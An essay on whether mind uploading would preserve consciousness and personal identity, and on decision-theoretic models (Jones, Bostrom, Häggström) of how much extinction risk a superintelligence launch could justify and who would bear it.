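Nobody can upload a human brain yet. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of how each neuron responds and changes, which an emulation would have to reproduce. AI that doesn't copy a brain is much further ahead, so AI based on human brains will probably not come first, and people may have to rely on smarter-than-human AI to develop uploading.

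In the 2012 symposium, Susan Greenfield argued that uploading would be very hard because neurons constantly adapt. Chalmers replied that a simulation could include the chemistry behind this adaptation, which makes the task longer but not impossible. The copy only has to match the original to within about the level of the brain's own background noise, so that it behaves as the person might have behaved.

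### Would an upload be conscious?

Uploading would do a person little good if the upload had no experiences. On *biological* theories of consciousness, only living things can be conscious, while on *functionalist* theories anything with the right internal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. Nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could, and he sees no difference in principle between the two.

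His main argument imagines replacing a conscious person's brain one neuron at a time:

1. Each artificial part responds to its inputs exactly as the original neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes.
2. As the replacement goes on, consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade away or remain.
3. It would not vanish suddenly, because then replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, could end a person's whole mental life.
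4. It would not fade, because then a person could lose most of their experience, such as all colour, while still believing that nothing had changed.
5. So consciousness remains, and the complete upload is conscious.

Defenders of biological theories of consciousness can point out that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers answers that wetness depends on material, but some properties depend only on organisation, so a simulated computer really is a computer. He thinks consciousness is more like being a computer than like being wet because of the replacement argument.

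The fourth step is the easiest to attack. The artificial parts guarantee that the person will say "nothing has changed" whether or not it is true, so these words are not evidence. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers could reply that these patients' thinking is impaired, whereas the person with a half-replaced brain reasons as well as ever. This makes fading hard to believe, but Chalmers says that it is logically possible, though strange.

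He also predicts that most people would stop doubting once they had friends and relatives with partly artificial brains. He is probably right, but their confidence wouldn't show that the friends' experience was intact, since the friends would act the same way if it had faded.

The argument also applies only to exact functional copies of brains that are already conscious. A language model isn't a copy of anyone's brain, so even if the argument succeeds, it leaves open whether such a model has experiences.

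### Would it be you?

A conscious upload might still be someone else. If you had a twin identical to you down to the last molecule, your twin would have the same kind of experiences as you. But if someone killed you, you would not survive as your twin.

Chalmers imagines a computer copying Dave's brain without harming it. There are then two people, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave, and that he keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while the original body is alive, it is hard to see how destroying that body could turn him into Dave. So destructive uploading seems to kill the original person and leave a copy.

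One way out is that Dave survives as his *closest continuer*, whoever is most closely connected to him. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave didn't exist, so your survival could depend on what happened to another body. Chalmers thinks the philosopher Derek Parfit gave a better reply for cases in which one person divides into two. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of your brain in separate bodies and both work well. You can't be identical to both resulting people, because they aren't identical to each other, but you might survive as both in the way that matters. Dave could survive as both BioDave and DigiDave in this sense.

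Philosophers disagree about what survival requires. On *psychological* views, a person survives if their memories and other mental states continue in the right way. On *biological* views, the brain or the organism has to survive. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17% towards a biological one. When asked about a teleporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy out of new matter, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death.

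The best argument that a person would survive uploading starts from gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work exactly the same way. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month. But if he survives every month, he survives all hundred, and by then his brain is entirely artificial. If a hundred months is safe, it is hard to see why ten hours would not be, or ten minutes. At the limit, surgeons replace the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading.

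The speed of replacement rises enormously over these steps. Replacing 86 billion neurons in a hundred months takes about 330 a second, and doing it in ten hours takes about 2.4 million a second. At some speed, the old and new parts may no longer have time to work together. Someone who thinks instant uploading is death can argue that a person survives gradual replacement because the old and new parts work together for a time. Similarly, a ship whose owners replace its planks one by one seems to remain the same ship, but a replica built from scratch doesn't.

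Chalmers finds both arguments strongly suggestive and knows that they can't both be right. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

### Why Chalmers would upload gradually

He hesitates partly because he is unsure what kind of question this is. On the *further-fact* view, you could know every physical and mental fact about Dave and DigiDave at each moment and still not know whether Dave had survived. On the *deflationary* view, there is nothing more to know once you know how the two are connected by memory, causation and body, and the only remaining question is how much to care about each connection. On this view, surviving a night's sleep also consists only of such connections.

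Chalmers doesn't know which view is right, but he thinks gradual uploading does best on both:

| | Gradual uploading | Instant destructive uploading |
|---|---|---|
| Further-fact view | Plausibly survival | Unclear |
| Deflationary view | Close to as good as ordinary survival | Reasonably close to as good |

Gradual uploading is the safest way to upload, mainly because it can keep one stream of consciousness going throughout if the person stays awake. But if a biological view is correct, the person still dies at some point, however slowly the surgeons work. Someone who takes that view seriously should compare gradual uploading with not uploading at all, an option the table leaves out. Chalmers would choose gradual uploading over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

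Three papers in the symposium questioned parts of this. According to Chalmers, Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider argued that destructive uploading would let a person jump from Australia to the United States without passing through the places in between, which objects don't do. Chalmers replied that Yale University moved from one town to another in 1713, perhaps just by decree. This refutes a rule about all objects, but universities exist partly because people agree that they do, and a decree couldn't move a tree. It is still unclear whether a person could make such a jump.

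Corabi and Schneider also argued that gradual uploading has a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into existence. Chalmers thinks they misunderstood the process. In his view, a working mind exists throughout, first 99% biological, then 98%, and so on, as it moves to the computer one neuron at a time.

Barry Dainton thinks that continuity of consciousness makes someone the same person over time, so gradual uploading preserves a person and destructive uploading doesn't. He deals with dreamless sleep by asking whether there would have been a single stream of consciousness if the sleeper had stayed conscious. He objected that if continuity settles whether someone survives, there is no further fact to discover. Chalmers conceded that this isn't clear-cut, but suggested that one stream of consciousness might conceivably start with one subject and end with another.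 Continuity would then be our best guide to survival but not a guarantee of it.

In Chalmers's account, Susan Blackmore takes the deflationary view further by holding that it is irrational, or at least not rational, to care specially about a future person because that person will be you. On her view, you can still want your projects to succeed and care about future people in general. Chalmers thinks this is the most consistent form of the deflationary view, but finds the special concern impossible to give up. He says that if people came to feel the same concern for their uploads, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival.

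### Replacing humans with better minds

If people neither uploaded their minds nor kept their influence, machines might replace them, which could be bad for humans but still good from a neutral standpoint. Chalmers says that either enhancing humans or creating an objectively better species could be the morally better choice.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses an extreme case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, and a superintelligence knows this and acts on it. It would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so it would kill us all.

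Bostrom suggests that humans could keep one galaxy. If the superintelligence could reach a billion galaxies, this would reduce the possible pleasure by a billionth. A strict maximiser would still object, but the example shows that, as long as there is room for both, the neutral standpoint gives very little reason to replace people rather than create better minds alongside them.

If there were no room for both humans and their successors, a lot would depend on whether the successors were conscious. If they weren't, they could do brilliant physics across the galaxy without anyone enjoying it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they would be conscious, and that their world would be ten times as good as ours if they were and worthless if they weren't. On average, replacing humanity would then be six times as good as keeping it. By this reasoning, replacement would be worthwhile at any chance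 above 10%, even though at 20%, for example, it would probably leave nobody to experience anything. That seems reckless when the mistake would be permanent and people could wait until they understood consciousness better.

Waiting might not tell us whether machines are conscious, since nobody has a device that detects consciousness. The replacement argument gives some reason to think that uploads would be conscious, but no reason to think that machines with a different design would be. Hutter is confident that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, though he offers this as a personal belief and doesn't argue for it.

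It also matters whether intelligence makes a life more valuable. People don't usually value a genius's life above anyone else's, though they do tend to value a human life above a mouse's. The gap in intelligence between AI++ and us would be at least as large as the gap between us and mice. But perhaps a human life matters more than a mouse's because it contains deeper relationships and richer experiences, and greater intelligence need not bring more of either.

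Hutter expects that, by default, software minds will compete for computing power, and that this will favour the minds that want it most. Because anyone could copy such a mind or restore it from a backup, individual lives would lose much of their value, and freezing or deleting a mind might come to seem acceptable. A world of conscious and brilliant minds could therefore be worse than ours, even from a neutral standpoint.

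Hutter also asks whether the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe could be a universal value. That species wouldn't have to be human. And if people survive gradual uploading, the successors could include some of us. A world without biological humans might then be good for the people who had uploaded, and a loss only for those who had refused or died before they could.

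## Whether the possible gains justify the risk

When McDermott and Dennett objected that other problems mattered more, Chalmers asked only that a hundred people think hard about even a 1% chance of a singularity. That would still leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. The thinking might turn out to be useless, but nobody could know that without doing a good deal of it.

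This argument is convincing mainly because thinking is cheap. A small chance of an enormous event can justify paying a hundred people to think about it, but that doesn't make it right to risk everyone's life or to ban machines that might save many lives.

### A rule for a single gamble

Suppose that people must either launch a superintelligence now or never build one. Let $V_0$ be the value of going on as we are and $V_1$ the value of the future if the launch succeeds, and count extinction as zero. If the probability of extinction is $p$, launching is better on average when

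$$(1-p)\,V_1 > V_0, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{V_0}{V_1}$$

If success would make the future 1.5 times as good, $V_1 = 1.5\,V_0$ and the gamble is worth taking when $p$ is below one third, which is the risk of playing Russian roulette with two bullets in a six-shooter. The limit rises to 90% if success would make the future ten times as good, and to 99.9% if it would make it a thousand times as good.

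The answer therefore depends on whether value has a ceiling. If it has none, a good enough future justifies any risk short of certain extinction. If it has one, the answer depends on how close we already are to it. People whose lives were already 95% as good as lives can be should accept at most a 5% risk of extinction, whatever the machines could do for them. Few lives are that good, but extra money seems to matter less to people who already have plenty.

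### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put numbers on this idea. (The journal version is *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).) In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the American rate, and each year of using it carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, consumption has grown from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, where $g$ is the growth rate, and the chance that humanity has survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

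$$\delta \, v(c) \le g$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so $v$ is about 6. If $\delta$ is 1%, the expected loss from the first year of AI is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. If $\delta$ is 2%, the loss is 12%, so people should never start.

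As people get richer, $v$ rises, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop when $v$ reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when $\gamma$ is above 1, well-being has a ceiling.

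| $\gamma$ | Best length of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

Jones's second model is closer to the single gamble. All the risk comes at launch, and a successful launch brings either 10% growth or infinite consumption straight away. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

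Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little if well-being has a ceiling. With $\gamma = 2$ and today's consumption set to $c = 1$, Jones's measure of well-being is $7 - 1/c$. Today's level is 6, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. By the rule for a single gamble, that justifies a risk of at most $1 - 6/7$, or about 14%. But people would also have become richer without AI, which on Jones's figures halves the limit to 7.1%.

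These are the highest risks that a launch would justify in the second model:

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk except certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

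When well-being has a ceiling, doubling the length of life raises the limit on acceptable risk far more than infinite wealth does, because extra consumption loses its value in the model while extra years do not. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the 1% chance of dying, so a life of constant well-being is worth $1/0.02 = 50$ good years. If mortality falls to 0.5%, it is worth $1/0.015 \approx 67$. That increase justifies a 25% risk even if no one gets richer.

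Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the limit for infinite consumption with $\gamma = 2$ falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also doubles the length of life, lowering the discount rate raises the limit from 30% to 91%. Part of this increase comes from his assumption of a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once fewer people die. In another example, he fixes the number of births and drops discounting, and doubling the length of life then justifies a risk of up to 50%.

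These limits are so high partly because people in the model must either accept the risk today or give up the longer lives for good.

### The cost of waiting

Most people who oppose launching a superintelligence now want to wait until it is safer, but about 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Suppose that a successful launch would save everyone still alive, that a failed one would kill them all, and that only people alive today count. A year's delay then has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, for example from 10% to 9.3%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch.) If new cures would arrive too slowly to save half of the people who die during the delay, even without the delay, a cut of less than 0.4 points would be enough.

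Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from this kind of reasoning that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a fatal disease. Everyone now alive will die without it, at a rate of 170,000 people a day. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live for about another 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy at any risk up to

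$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one third, because 60 is one and a half times 40.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. These are some of the best waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
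| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research lowers it slowly but steadily. If research makes no progress, waiting only adds deaths, and if progress is very fast, the risk is soon low enough to stop waiting.

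The short waits depend heavily on how Bostrom models death. In his model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. To give people 40 more years on average, he sets $m_0$ at a constant 1/40, or 2.5%. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. Real people also have about 40 years left, but most of their deaths come late in that period, so a short delay costs fewer lives than the model implies. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait in the table becomes one of more than 11 years. (The true answer would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.)

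Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the wait. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, they should launch at once. Bostrom adds that extra years may be worth less to someone who already expects many of them. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, although the rule for a single gamble implies they should be indifferent.

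He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing a capable system quickly and then pausing before using it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can test it and use it in their work. The best pause at that point is often a few months or a few years, longer than any pause AI companies made in 2026. He also warns that a badly run pause could drive the work to less careful countries or become a permanent ban.

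In *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had stopped at the best nearby option and missed better ones further away. In the corrected results, pausing is the best option in some cases.

### People who do not exist yet

The calculations of delay so far have counted only people alive today. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) includes everyone who might ever live. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies has about $10^{13}$ stars, and that each could support about $10^{10}$ people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling the stars means the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives.

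This sounds like an argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percentage point of risk is worth

$$0.01 \times 10^9 = 10^7 \text{ years}$$

or ten million years of delay. A one-year delay would pay for itself if it cut the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, about seven million times less than when only present people count.

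Most people's views probably lie in between. Suppose all future generations together count for only ten times as much as the people alive today. Extinction is then eleven times as bad, but a year's delay still means deaths only among people alive today. To be worthwhile, the delay therefore has to cut the risk by about 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.7. Even a fairly weak concern for the future makes waiting much more attractive.

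The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people would die of old age. The 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves future generations for later work. It also states that its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy.

Critics think this was a strange part of the problem to single out. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth, but that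 it may be part of a more plausible view.

The example of earlier generations is a strong one. The rule for a single gamble would have allowed people in 1800 to take a 50% risk of extinction to double their own lives. If they had taken it, there would have been a 50% chance that nobody alive today would have been born.

Jones acknowledges a related gap in his model. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, since if only 10% died, the survivors could rebuild and have children.

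### Invented probabilities and tiny chances

All of these rules depend on a probability that nobody can estimate reliably. Jones says that his yearly risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". With $\gamma = 1$, the best choice in his model is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and never to start if it is 2%. Published estimates of the total risk range from under 1% to near certainty, so they fall on both sides of almost every limit in his tables. The models are still useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two people could agree about the risk and still reach opposite conclusions if one expects AI to double the length of life and the other expects it only to make people richer.

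Uncertainty about the risk is also a reason to find out more before launching. Suppose that success would make the future half as good again, and that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%. The average is 20%, below the limit of one third, so launching now looks worthwhile. Its expected value is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ times that of going on as we are. If a test could first show which risk was the real one, people could launch in the safe case and hold back in the dangerous one, which is worth

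$$\tfrac12 (0.99 \times 1.5) + \tfrac12 (1) \approx 1.24$$

If delaying a year for testing causes a 0.7% loss, the gain more than makes up for it. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a model with repeated tests, in which the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and otherwise wait. He assumes the tests could detect a terrible system but couldn't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

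Very small changes in risk create a different problem, because no one can measure them. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That is $10^8$ lives for a change of $10^{-8}$ in the probability, which implies a future of at least $10^{16}$ lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls feeling uneasy about politicians taking this claim literally. A government could claim to have reduced the risk by that much and use the claim to excuse almost any harm.

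The same kind of argument can support haste as well as caution. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years could be worth an enormous amount to people alive today. In either case, a large enough gain can outweigh any loss. Limiting how much value an outcome can have would block both arguments, but then a future with a trillion happy people might count as hardly better than one with a billion.

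Chalmers's 1% argument avoids most of this problem. People take a one in a hundred chance seriously in ordinary life, and a hundred people's working time is a small commitment. The argument would have been much weaker if he had used it to demand that everyone else stop working on climate change.

### Who would have to agree

In Bostrom's comparison with surgery, the patient normally decides whether to have the operation. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence.

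Bostrom told Kulveit that a person can work out which choice would serve people's interests without settling who should make it. This is fair, but it means a favourable calculation doesn't give anyone permission to act. A surgeon who is sure an operation would lengthen your life still needs your consent.

A surgeon can also operate only on patients who agree, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. If 60% of the world voted in favour, more than 3 billion people would face a risk that they had rejected or were too young to vote on. A ban would also affect people who opposed it, since dying people might lose a treatment they wanted. But denying someone a possible cure is usually less serious than exposing them against their will to a risk of being killed.

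It isn't clear how people would vote. Häggström expects that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. A commenter on Bostrom's paper cites research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. That suggests they may care less about future generations than Bostrom's critics do, but it doesn't show that they would risk their own lives.

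### Who gains and who bears the risk

A launch that is good on average could still be a bad bet for many people. Suppose success would add 20 years to every life. By the rule for a single gamble, someone with 10 years left, who would then have 30, should accept a risk of up to 67%. Someone with 60 years left, who would then have 80, should accept no more than 25%.

Income makes a similar difference. In Jones's simpler model with $\gamma = 2$, a person who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while one who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to people who are old, sick or poor is a reason to launch sooner.

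This conclusion depends on those people getting a share of the benefits. Extinction would kill everyone, but the gains from success could go mostly to the owners of a few companies. Suppose success would make a farmer's life 5% better and a company founder's life ten times better. The farmer should accept at most a 5% risk of extinction, but the founder, who is much more likely to make the decision, should accept a risk of up to 90%.

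Better safety methods could make this worse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that selfish people should be willing to accept more. If a new method cut the risk from 95% to 85%, the founder, who would have refused to launch before, would now go ahead. Everyone else would then face an 85% risk from a launch that would not otherwise have happened.

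Sharing the gains more widely would bring these interests closer together. If the farmer's life became 50% better, they could reasonably accept a risk of up to one third. But before the launch, when people could still refuse, they would have to trust a promise to share the gains, and they might have no way to enforce it afterwards. If the launch failed, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.
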